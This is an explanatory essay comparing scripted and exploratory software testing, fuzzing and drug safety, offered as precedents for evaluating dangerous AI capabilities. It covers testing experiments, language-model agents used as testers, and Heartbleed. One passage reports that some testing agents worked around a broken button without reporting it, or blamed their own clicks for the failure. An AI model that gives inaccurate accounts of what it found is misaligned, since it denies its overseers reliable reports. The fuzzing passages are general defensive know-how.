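# Exploratory and scripted testing in software, fuzzing and drug safety as precedents for assessing dangerous AI capabilities

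## Planned tests and open search in three fields

People who check a complex product for harm can list the failures they fear in advance and test for each, or they can search without a list and see what goes wrong. Software engineers, security researchers and drug regulators have done both for decades. The companies and government institutes that assess AI models now face the same choice when they look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon.

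A small example shows the difference. Suppose a clinic's website asks new patients for their date of birth. The form must accept any real date from 1 January 1900 to today and show an error message for anything else. A tester turns these requirements into a list of cases: an ordinary date in 1985, the first and last dates allowed, the day before the first and the day after the last, 30 February, a row of letters, and an empty field. The form handles all eight correctly. A month later, a patient mistypes and enters 29 February 1900. The form accepts it, although that date never existed because 1900 was not a leap year.

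The tester's list was sensible. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024), a standard reference in the profession, describes much the same method, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, take a case from each class, and add cases near the edges, where faults tend to cluster. But any list is finite, while the set of possible inputs is usually infinite.

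### Specifications, faults and failures

The programmer's instructions are a specification, a written statement of what a product should do, which testers can use to check its behaviour. When the form accepts a date that never existed, that is a failure, an undesired effect that somebody can observe. The cause inside the program is a fault. Here the programmer assumed that every fourth year is a leap year and forgot that century years qualify only if they are divisible by 400. A fault can remain in a program for years without producing a failure if nobody enters the input that triggers it. Tracing a failure back to its fault can also be hard, because several different changes to the code might each make the failure disappear. The IEEE Computer Society notes that there is no general theory for deciding which fault was the cause.

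Testers disagree about whether a failure requires a specification. The textbook chapter *Failures, Errors, and Faults* defines a program failure as any behaviour that is incorrect under a given specification. The IEEE Computer Society also lets testers compare behaviour with users' needs or unwritten expectations. An earlier draft of its guide mentioned only specified behaviour, and the testing specialist Cem Kaner objected in *SWEBOK Problems, Part 2* that much testing is done without any statement of what should happen. One of his examples was exploratory testing, in which a person learns about the product, designs tests and runs them at the same time. The wider definition is more useful for assessing harm, because under the narrow one a product that does exactly what its specification demands cannot fail, however much damage it does.

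No specification covers everything that a general-purpose AI model should and should not do, so assessors of dangerous capabilities often start from a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and what an AI model would contribute. A threat model might describe a small group with no laboratory training that tries to make a biological weapon, gets stuck when its experiments fail, and turns to an AI model for advice. An assessor who accepts this account will test how well the AI model diagnoses failed experiments. The threat model guides the assessor's tests as the date rules guided the clinic's tester, but it describes what somebody might do with the product rather than what the product should do.

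### New instances and new kinds

The leap-year failure was an unanticipated instance of a kind of failure the tester was already watching for. She had tried 30 February because she knew that forms sometimes accept impossible dates. An unanticipated kind of failure is one that nobody was watching for, as when the sedative thalidomide turned out to cause birth defects.

More effort reliably helps testers find instances of a problem they are already checking for. A computer can enter all 47,244 combinations of day, month and year from 1900 to 2026 (31 × 12 × 127) into a form in moments and find the leap-year error. Repeating the test a thousand times would not reveal that the form also sends patients' birth dates to an advertising company, because the test checks only whether the form accepts or refuses a date.

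Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of probing an AI model with hostile inputs to draw out unsafe responses. Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers beat human ones on the standard benchmarks, but a benchmark contains only the harms its designers chose, and searching harder among those will not reveal one they left out. The paper's main precedent is cryptography. For roughly two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. Then in 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and human procedure. Researchers with a different background devised the attacks that recover a secret key from the time a computation takes or the current it draws, after decades of progress in automated codebreaking had produced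 none of them.

A second precedent in the same paper fits less well. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Gaikwad treats this as the same pattern, but wrong readings are a failure that every maker of measuring instruments expects. The manufacturers could have found the problem by running their usual test on more dark-skinned people, whereas finding the timing attacks required someone to think of a new thing to test. The argument also covers only searches confined to a fixed list, so it leaves open how well an automated system would do if asked to propose missing categories.

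### Three fields with long records

The IEEE Computer Society defines software testing as running a program on a chosen set of cases and deciding whether each outcome is the expected one. In scripted testing, someone writes the cases in advance, each with its inputs and expected result, as the clinic's tester did. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. This limit applies however testers choose their cases.

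A fuzzer runs a program on very many automatically generated or mutated inputs, most of them nonsense, and checks for signs of failure such as a crash. Security researchers use fuzzing to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. The search is open with respect to inputs, but someone has to choose the signs of failure beforehand, so fuzzing mostly finds new instances of known kinds of failure.

Drug safety combines planned tests with an open search for harms. Before a regulator lets a company sell a medicine, the company tests it in stages, ending with trials on patients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States made such approval compulsory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Once a medicine is on sale, pharmacovigilance is used to detect, assess and prevent harms from it. Much of this work relies on reports of adverse events. An adverse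 event is any harmful medical occurrence after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it, and doctors can report events that no trial protocol mentioned.

### Why AI evaluators look to older fields

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues make the fullest case for borrowing from other fields. They argue that fixed benchmarks are a poor guide to how AI systems perform and misbehave once people use them, and that transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals went through crises before they had evaluation the public could trust. They draw three lessons: measurements must track real-world performance, evaluators must keep revising what they measure, and lasting institutions must be funded.

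Two of the examples Weidinger and colleagues give concern unanticipated harms. Car safety efforts first focused on the driver, through driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to seat belts and the design of the car, and European rules later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. These changes added whole categories to what counted as a safe car. The other example is the heart inflammation that some people developed after COVID-19 vaccination. Weidinger and colleagues consider such unexpected side effects "nearly impossible to anticipate" before release. A US database of adverse-event reports helped researchers discover the inflammation, and a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation followed for boys aged 12 to 17.

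Other papers have borrowed more selectively. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares current AI evaluation with early drug approvals, in which a small trial with no observed harm counted as evidence of safety. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) draw on clinical trials and aviation to argue that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting keep information reliable where private incentives do not.

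Weidinger and colleagues also list what sets generative AI apart. Developers build these systems to be open-ended, so it is hard to define what to measure. The same input can produce different outputs, and long-running conversations may create risks over time. Such differences can undermine some lessons from other fields but not others, and philosophers have developed a way to judge which lessons still apply.

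### When a precedent is a good argument

To argue from precedent is to reason that because drugs resemble AI models in certain known respects, AI models probably share some further feature of drugs, or have something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

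Mary Hesse, whose *Models and Analogies in Science* appeared in 1966, looked at what connects the features within each of the things compared. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table that someone might draw up to ask whether humans live on the moon:

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
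| humans | ? |

Hesse used "horizontal relations" for the similarities and differences across the table, and "vertical relations" for the connections, typically causal, down each column. People need air to live but do not need a round planet, so the shared shape does not support the conclusion and the missing atmosphere defeats it. Hesse required that the two things have observable similarities, that the features of the familiar one be causally connected, and that the unfamiliar one not be known to lack an essential feature.

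Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted "electrical fluid" in the laboratory. He relied on a dozen properties that lightning and the fluid shared, without knowing of any causal link between those properties and the attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody can tell which differences are essential until they know what the analogy is supposed to prove. Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), proposes a looser standard: the person arguing must state a clear relationship in the familiar case, and it must be possible for that relationship to hold in the new one. A single critical difference can rule this out, however many similarities there are. John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme will work and holds that the strength of each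 analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared. Whichever view is right, someone choosing a test method has much the same task, which is to find out what produced the result in the old field and check whether it is present in the new one.

The vaccine reports were useful because doctors can diagnose heart inflammation, patient and doctor both knew about the recent injection, and neither had much reason to hide it. A database of AI incidents would need a counterpart to each of these to expose unforeseen harms in the same way. It isn't enough that AI models, like vaccines, reach enormous numbers of people after limited testing. The counterparts may exist when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but when someone uses a model to prepare an attack, the person who knows most about the incident has every reason to hide it.

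A difference between drugs and AI systems can undermine one argument drawn from drug safety without affecting another. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which came out of a workshop on medical AI, warns that a drug usually has a stable composition, while an AI system may change through updates, retraining or shifts in its data. This is a serious objection to the argument that a system is still safe because it passed a trial last year. It does not weaken the warning that small trials can miss rare harms. A trial of 100 people has a better than one-in-three chance of missing a harm that affects one person in 100, and the same calculation applies to 100 prompts, provided that they resemble what real users will type.

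### Five questions for every field

The features that made a method work, or kept it from working, tend to come to light in the answers to five questions.

1. Who chooses where to look? It may be a tester with a list, a random generator, or the public through its complaints, and each has blind spots. From 1977 to 1993, as Gaikwad recounts, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women of childbearing potential out of most early-phase trials, so early data on doses and side effects came mainly from men.
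2. How does anyone recognise a failure? Testers call whatever decides this an oracle. It can be a person or a mechanism, and the IEEE Computer Society allows for cases in which it reaches no verdict. A crash is hard to mistake. A slightly wrong answer may pass unnoticed.
3. How do the searchers measure thoroughness? Programmers can count the lines of code that their tests have executed, and a drug company can count patients and months of follow-up. Nobody has a total against which to count the kinds of harm still unexamined.
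4. How much harm occurs before detection? A program that crashes on a fuzzer's test machine hurts no one, whereas an adverse-event report usually begins with a patient who is already ill.
5. Can anyone repair or withdraw the product? The clinic's programmer can correct the leap-year rule in minutes. A drug company cannot repair a molecule, but it can change the dose, add a warning or stop selling. An AI developer can retrain or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and has no means of recalling one whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, other people have already downloaded.

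## Scripted and exploratory software testing

Software testers have long disagreed about whether the person who plans the tests or the person who runs them should decide what to examine. In scripted testing, the planner decides, and the person running the tests only compares the results with the expected ones. In principle this work is mechanical, and a computer can often do it.

In exploratory testing, the same person designs and runs the tests at the same time. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, quote the definition from the 2004 edition of the IEEE Computer Society's guide: "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". Under this definition, testers do not fix their tests in a plan beforehand. They use what they learn from one test to design the next. For example, a tester who notices that a text editor pauses when it wraps a long line might next try wrapping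 ten thousand long lines. Clicking at random and ignoring what happens is not exploratory testing, because it involves no learning.

Testers worked this way before the term "exploratory testing" existed. Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook on testing included "error guessing", in which an experienced tester guesses where a program is likely to contain errors and tests those places. Myers did not explain how to do this well, and later books mostly treated such testing as an ad hoc extra. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) dates the term to 1983 and credits it to Kaner and the tester James Bach. It reached textbooks in the late 1990s, and in 1999 Bach described an exploratory procedure for checking whether an application qualified for Microsoft's Windows certification logo.

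Managers complained that they could not tell what an exploratory tester had covered. In 2000 Jonathan Bach published a method to address this, called session-based test management. Each session begins with a charter, a short statement of what to test and what sort of problem to look for. The tester works for a fixed period, for which Bach suggested 90 minutes, and keeps a log. Afterwards the tester reviews the session report with a test lead, who gives feedback and accepts the report. A software tool then scans the stored reports to show how much time went into each activity and how many sessions are complete.

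Afzal and colleagues print a charter they gave to people testing a text editor. It lists the features to cover, in two levels of priority. They ask the tester to think as both an occasional and an advanced user would, and recommend trying invalid inputs, unusual combinations and mistakes a user might make. One question in the charter is whether a function does anything it should not. The charter does not give any particular inputs or expected results.

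### Where the line falls

The testing consultant Michael Bolton, in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, treats "scripted" and "exploratory" as the ends of a scale, like cold and hot. A test's place on the scale depends on how far the tester, rather than the document, controls the next action. By this measure, the text-editor charter is exploratory despite its length, because the tester still chooses every input. If someone added twelve inputs with their expected outputs and told the tester to work through them, it would be a script even if it were still called a charter.

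Checklists are harder to place on Bolton's scale because their position depends on how people use them. One tester may tick off each item in order, whatever happens. Another may see something odd at item four, spend an hour on it and never reach item five. The second tester is much nearer the exploratory end, because what she found changed what she did next.

*WebTestBench* (2026) describes an automated system in which one AI agent turns the instructions for building a web application into a checklist, and another agent carries out each item and records a verdict. This is scripted testing because the checklist fixes the tests before they are run, regardless of who or what wrote it or how recently. In *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), which examines how people test software built on language models, one participant reported manual exploratory testing that "included a test plan for reproducibility".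 The label "exploratory" fits if the plan set out the aims and left a record that others could follow, but not if it fixed the tests beforehand.

Testers also turn discoveries into scripts. Suppose someone exploring the clinic's date form enters 29 February 1900 and the form accepts it. The programmer corrects the leap-year rule and adds that date to the scripted tests that a computer runs after every change. Most teams that use both approaches need this step, because otherwise the fault can come back unnoticed.

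### What each approach does best

The case for scripts rests largely on that last example. When programmers change a program they often break something that used to work, and a regression test, which repeats an old check after a change, will catch this only if it repeats the check exactly. Scripts also let a customer or regulator read what the tester was supposed to do, and let a manager divide the cases among twenty people without having them all test the same feature. Itkonen and Mäntylä, whose experiments mostly favour exploration for the effort it saves, accept that scripts may be better for accountability, contracts and tracking coverage (the share of the product that the tests have exercised). They expect these benefits to grow with the size of the organisation and the number of regression rounds.

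The case for exploratory testing is strongest where nobody knows enough to write good scripts. In 2002 Våga and Amland, two testing practitioners, described a multinational company that had two days to test a web publishing system with little documentation, while developers were still changing it. The 14 testers were mainly ordinary users with two days of training. They reported about 150 defects, and the developers needed three months to fix the 65 most critical before the system could go into use. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how scripted testing would have done. But a script must include an expected result, and much of the information needed to write scripts did not exist.

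Exploratory testing also draws on knowledge that testers may be unable to write down in advance. Itkonen (2011), in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, combined a student experiment with case studies and observation in companies, and concluded that personal knowledge played an important part in recognising failures. He also found it a practical way to involve people who know the product's field but are not professional testers. This dependence on individuals is also a weakness. In 2005, companies using exploratory testing told Itkonen and a colleague that they struggled to manage coverage and that results varied with the tester.

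The advantage of scripts is limited even in regression testing. The testing author James Whittaker argued that repeating the same tests finds few new bugs, so testers should vary their data and conditions on each round. Afzal and colleagues note that experiments have not yet supported this claim. A team can also follow his advice without dropping its scripts, by automating the old checks and having people test the variations.

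### The dispute over ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

In 2014 the disagreement became a public dispute over a standard. The year before, the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE had published the first three parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, on the concepts, processes and documentation of software testing. In August 2014 the testing consultant James Christie criticised the standard at a conference in New York. The International Society for Software Testing then launched a petition asking ISO to withdraw the published parts and suspend the next two.

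The petitioners formally objected that an ISO standard requires consensus, which professional testers had not reached. Opponents, including James Bach and Bolton, also feared that customers would write the standard into contracts and that testers would then spend their time producing documents to prove compliance. Stuart Reid, who led the working group, replied that compliance was voluntary, that organisations could tailor the standard, and that it covered exploratory testing. ISO published the next two parts in 2015 and 2016.

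Reid's reply does not fully address the worry about contracts. Even if a standard permits exploratory testing, a purchaser may still ask for scripts, because it is easier to count documents than to judge a tester's skill. Whether the extra documents help testers find more failures is a separate question, on which there was some experimental evidence by 2014.

### Three experiments with a text editor

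Itkonen, Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published the first direct comparison in 2007. They recruited 79 master's students on a testing course in Helsinki and gave them jEdit, an open-source text editor, with about two dozen extra faults planted in each of two sets of features. Every student tested one set with scripts and the other without, in a random order, spending 90 minutes on each set. The students had written their own scripts beforehand, which took them seven hours on average.

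Testers found an average of 6.37 valid defects with scripts and 7.04 without them, where a "defect" is a distinct misbehaviour that the researchers could confirm. If the method made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about 9 experiments out of 100 (p = 0.088). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100. Scripted sessions did produce significantly more false reports, about twice as many, which included duplicates, reports nobody could understand, and defects that did not exist.

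The time limit may have put scripted testing at a disadvantage, since students could have run out of time before using all their scripts. Itkonen and Mäntylä therefore repeated the experiment with 51 students, fewer features and no time limit. This time students found slightly more defects with scripts, averaging 6.06 against 5.47 (p = 0.093). Scripted testing took 19.5 hours, including 14.1 hours writing the scripts, while exploratory testing took 4.6 hours. Scripted testing again produced more false reports, 2.90 per student against 1.84.

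Itkonen and Mäntylä conclude that the approaches do not differ in how many defects they reveal. This is slightly stronger than their data support, because the two small, opposite and nonsignificant differences could also reflect a modest real effect that depends on the time available, as they themselves suggest. Unlike the original experiment, the replication did not control the order of the tasks, and 48 of the 51 students did the scripted task first, so most of them already knew jEdit better when they began to explore.

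Afzal and colleagues used the same editor and one of the same sets of planted faults. They divided 70 people (46 students and 24 professionals from three companies) into two equal groups and gave each group 90 minutes. Unlike in the earlier study, the scripted group had to write its test cases as well as run them in that time. It found 1.83 defects per person, while the exploratory group found 8.34, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

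| Experiment | Participants | Hours with scripts | Hours exploring | Defects with scripts | Defects exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 original | 79 students | about 7 writing, 1.5 testing | 1.5 | 6.37 | 7.04 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | 14.1 writing, 5.4 testing | 4.6 | 6.06 | 5.47 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students, 24 professionals | 1.5 in all | 1.5 | 1.83 | 8.34 |

The results differ mainly because the studies counted design time differently. The 2007 study did not include the students' seven hours of writing in the time for scripted testing. Afzal and colleagues included all the writing time, and allowed less than a quarter of those seven hours for writing and running the tests together. Their result supports exploratory testing when a manager has one afternoon and no existing scripts, but it provides little evidence about teams that already have good scripts.

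Such a team could hope to recover the time spent writing scripts by reusing them. Suppose that scripts take *W* hours to write and *R* hours to run once, and that an exploratory round takes *E* hours. After *n* rounds, scripted testing has taken *W* + *nR* hours and exploration *nE*, so if *E* is greater than *R*, scripts take less total time once *n* is greater than *W*/(*E* − *R*). In the replication, *W* was 14.1, *R* was 5.4 and *E* was 4.6. Running the scripts by hand took longer than exploring, so at those rates reusing them would never save time. If a computer ran them in almost no time, they would take less total time from the fourth round (14.1/4.6 ≈ 3.1), not counting the work of automating them. This comparison is rough, because students' first attempts are a poor basis for predicting later rounds, and because repeated scripts check that old features still work, while testers can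 look somewhere else in a new exploratory round.

Afzal and colleagues also sorted the defects by how many inputs or conditions a tester had to combine to trigger them. Exploration found 30 of the hardest defects, which needed three or more, and scripted testing found 2. They take this as evidence that exploration is better at finding complicated failures. Most of the gap, though, arises because the scripted group found far fewer defects overall. If the hardest defects had made up the same share of its total as in the exploratory group, it would have found about six. The paper's figures for the scripted group are also inconsistent. The total is 64 in one place and 62 in another, and a breakdown by type of participant adds up to 51 and includes none of the hardest defects. Exploration found more defects overall whichever total is used, but the claim about complicated failures is based on very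 few cases.

### What the defect counts leave out

Bolton, who advocates exploratory testing, wrote that he would have liked to cite the 2007 experiment in its support but could not. Of the 79 students, 63 had never tested software before. He compared the experiment to a study of novice jugglers, who will drop about as many objects whether they juggle balls or knives. He complained that the paper left the seven hours of preparation out of its measure of efficiency and did not mention them until its eighth page. He also objected that it reported only the number of bugs, not which ones each approach found or missed, or how the testers had thought.

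Later studies have answered some of these objections. Itkonen and Mäntylä counted the writing time in their replication. Bolton had also seen no sign that the students learned to explore, but Itkonen and Mäntylä report that both groups of students attended a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing. Afzal and colleagues included professionals, who did somewhat better than the students with either method, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 12 professionals in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of experience.

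Bolton's objection to the single session is still valid. Exploratory testers normally return to the same area several times, using what they learn in early sessions to decide where to look more closely in later ones. An experiment with only one session leaves out much of the learning that is supposed to make the approach work.

These experiments also provide very little evidence about finding new kinds of failure. Everyone in them knew what a text editor should do and could check the user's guide when in doubt. The researchers accepted defects that they had not planted or seen before, but these were mostly of familiar types, such as missing functions and wrong results. In the replication, the students together found 40 different defects by exploring and 44 with scripts, out of 46 in total, and the mix of types was nearly the same. This is roughly what we would expect when the same people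 look for the same sorts of fault in a familiar program. The results give no estimate of how often an explorer would notice a harm that nobody had thought to test for.

### Language-model agents as exploratory testers

Since 2025, researchers have tried using AI agents for exploratory testing. In these agents, a language model examines a screen or a program's code and chooses what to click, type or run next. Agents are cheap enough to explore hundreds of applications. Results so far suggest that they are good at reaching the place where a failure occurs but much worse at recognising the failure.

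Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the clearest test of this, *SWEeper-Bench*. They took 200 real bugs from 200 open-source web applications, restored the faulty versions, and gave each agent roughly a one-line charter, such as a request to find and fix issues in a named feature. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6, repaired the chosen bug in 59.0% of the tasks. When five of the other agents were given a description of the bug, their scores rose from between 35% and 51.5% to about 96%, so they could repair nearly all the bugs once somebody had found them.

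One of the bugs was in Focalboard, a project management tool. When a user shared a board with a colleague, the board never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. Seeing this took nine steps and two accounts. Yao and colleagues looked closely at four agents, all of which reached the empty sidebar. Two treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra went on to other problems. Claude Opus 5 wrongly judged the behaviour to be intended, because the application's existing automated test scripts did not expect the sidebar to change.

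Across all the runs that Yao and colleagues analysed, agents reached the right feature 75% of the time and identified the faulty behaviour 50% of the time. Three agents did better with 40 minutes than with 20, but no better with 60 or 80. That comparison used 40 tasks, which is too few to be sure. The agents also needed to be told to explore. Without an instruction to test in the browser as a user would, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser in 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 did so in 6, and GLM 5.3's success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%.

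*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in phone apps. The study used 508 known defects from 61 Android apps and scored each step of an agent's testing separately. Agents built for programming averaged 94% for reaching the right screen, 86% for triggering the defect and 51% for reporting it. The best of them, Claude Code running a Claude model, reported 57% of the defects.

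These agents miss defects partly because developers train them to complete tasks. In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some agents worked around a dead button without reporting it, while others blamed the failure on their own misplaced click. Gao and colleagues divided the work among three components. One operates the app, another stops it when something unexpected happens, and a third decides whether the app or the agent was at fault. With three attempts at each task, this raised the share of defects found from 27% to 48%. They used older and mostly smaller models than the two studies above, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

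Chen and colleagues got larger gains by adding a checking component to agents they had not retrained. One small model went from reporting 7% of the defects to 57%, and the best combination reached 71%. But the checker compares each app's behaviour with rules for how that app should work. The researchers had drawn these rules from developers' bug reports and similar material, and each known defect had at least one applicable rule. The improvement shows how much agents gain from knowing what correct behaviour looks like. An explorer facing a new product will often lack such rules.

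All three studies measure success against bugs that had already been reported. Yao and colleagues give no credit for other real problems an agent fixes, and they chose bugs that any user would agree were bugs. Their scores may therefore understate how useful the agents are, and they do not measure how well the agents discover new kinds of failure.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Web Testing*, came closer to an open search. They sent an agent to 120 academics' personal websites without planting any faults. It found 29 real problems, but 85% of its reports were false, so a person had to check six or seven reports for each real problem. Many of the false reports arose because the browser-control software could not open some PDF files and the agent blamed the websites. To estimate what the agent had missed, the researchers inspected 80 of the sites and found 32 bugs, of which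 it had caught 19. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and ran it once per site. They had also told it which common faults to look for, and most of what it found was of that sort, especially broken or misdirected links, though it also found a spring course syllabus that listed a "fall break".

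## Fuzzing and the bugs it has found

On a stormy night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line. Rain caused noise on the line, which added stray characters to his commands. He had expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic programs that people used every day.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) turned this accident into an experiment, described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which a computing journal published in 1990. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time, and fed its output to 88 standard programs, including text editors, compilers and a mail program, on seven versions of UNIX. They tested between 49 and 85 programs on each of six versions, and only one program on the seventh. On each of the six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs tested crashed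 or hung, for example by looping forever.

Nothing else counted as a failure, so a program that accepted the random input and produced a wrong answer passed. The tests took very little effort because nobody had to work out what each program should have done with thousands of lines of random text.

One of the six systems, IBM's AIX, was a released product that had been through commercial testing, yet 12 of its 49 programs failed. AIX had the lowest failure rate, so its testing may have helped somewhat, but it still missed many faults. Miller and colleagues concluded that random input finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find.

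Follow-up studies found that programs improved unevenly. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in 1995 and found every system more reliable than in 1990, though failure rates were still significant. About a decade later, Miller, Cooksey and Moore applied the same method to Apple's computers in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*. Only 7% of the command-line programs crashed, but 22 of the 30 graphical programs crashed or hung.

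### The coverage-guided loop

Miller's method is called blackbox fuzzing because the fuzzer uses no information about the inside of the program. It sends an input and checks whether the program crashes or hangs. This works well on programs that accept any text, but many programs immediately reject a file that does not begin in the right way.

Suppose a program reads lists of bird sightings from files, and every valid file must begin with the letters BIRD. Each letter occupies one byte, which can take 256 values, so four random bytes have one chance in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, of being right. Almost every random input would fail this first check and never reach the rest of the code.

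One remedy is to describe the file format to the fuzzer beforehand. *Fix all the bugs*, a set of slides on fuzzing, rates this template-based approach as more effective than purely random input but laborious. The alternative is coverage-guided or greybox fuzzing, which gives the fuzzer a little information from inside the program. A tool adds instructions to the program to record which parts of the code each input executes. In *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) credit a fuzzer called AFL with making the idea popular.

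If the bird program checks the four letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, the fuzzer works as follows.

1. It starts from a seed, an example input that a person has supplied. Here the seed is AAAA, which the program rejects at the first letter.
2. It mutates the seed by making copies with small random changes, such as AAxA or 7AAA.
3. It runs the program on each copy and records which code was executed. Nearly all the copies fail at the first letter, just as the seed did, and the fuzzer discards them.
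4. Sooner or later it tries BAAA. The program moves on to check the second letter, and since no earlier input reached that code, the fuzzer keeps BAAA as a new starting point.
5. It repeats the process with BAAA, and in time reaches BIAA, BIRA and BIRD.

If each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value, the chance of changing the right byte to the right value is 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024. The fuzzer needs four such successes, which take about 4,096 attempts on average if it always works from its newest discovery. Guessing all four letters at once would take about a million times as many. Once past the header, the fuzzer gets further into the program the same way. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, reports that AFL has even produced JPEG images "out of thin air".

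The method depends on the fuzzer being able to detect partial success. If the program compared all four letters in a single step, BAAA would run the same code as AAAA, so the fuzzer would discard it. The easiest solution is to supply a real bird file as the seed.

Like an exploratory tester, a coverage-guided fuzzer uses the result of one test to choose the next. But its only feedback is which code ran. If the program listed a penguin sighting in the Sahara, a person might become curious about how it handles locations, but the error would not affect the fuzzer's choice of tests.

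In December 2016, Google announced OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Five months later, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) update reported that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the date of the latest totals on the service's own page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

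Bug counts in academic papers are less dependable. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on fuzzing and found that some researchers had obtained entries of questionable quality in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and could not fully confirm them. These findings are a good reason to doubt claims that one fuzzer is better than another, but they do little to undermine the OSS-Fuzz record, which includes tens of thousands of bugs that programmers thought worth fixing.

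### Choosing what to fuzz

To deliver a fuzzer's inputs, programmers write a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to a chosen function in the program. The documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, another coverage-guided fuzzer, calls this the "target function", and Google calls it a fuzz target.

The choice of harness limits what the fuzzer can find, because the fuzzer searches freely only within the code that someone has chosen to test. A harness for the clinic website might pass each input to the function that checks dates of birth. The fuzzer could test that function billions of times without ever running the code that decides who may open a patient's record.

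Google's work with language models shows how much this choice matters. In 2023 its engineers began using a model to write fuzz targets. The system drafts a target, fixes compilation errors, runs it, and fixes obvious mistakes. It then runs the target longer and examines any crashes. In November 2024 Google reported that the new targets had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

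The new targets also exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Google's engineers think it had probably been there for two decades, and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. More computer time would not have helped, because those targets gave the fuzzer no way to reach the faulty code.

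A function that already has a harness can still contain undiscovered bugs. Google found a new vulnerability in a function of cJSON, a data-handling library, even though people had written a harness for that function. The same code can behave differently under different settings, and a harness may try only some of those settings.

### Heartbleed

The best-known test of what fuzzing can find is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, after two years in released versions. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and other secrets. Wheeler describes a breach at the American company Community Health Systems that began with Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

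Two teams found Heartbleed independently within a fortnight. According to Wheeler, Neel Mehta and his colleagues at Google discovered it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 2 April with a new feature of their fuzzing tool. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* reports that they were updating this feature, which they had designed to recognise previously undetected kinds of vulnerability.

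A fuzzer found Heartbleed, but it was a specialised one with an unusual detector, and people reading the code found the bug first. Ordinary fuzzers missed it because they detect failures by checking for crashes. The faulty code read past the end of a block of memory, and a program that does this usually keeps running.

A year later, the security writer Hanno Böck tested whether AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, could have found the bug (Böck 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found*). AFL could only feed files to a program, but the faulty code handled messages from a network. Böck therefore wrote a harness in which two copies of OpenSSL exchanged messages, saved those messages as files, and let AFL alter the first message. He also used Address Sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. AFL found Heartbleed in about six hours on his test machine.

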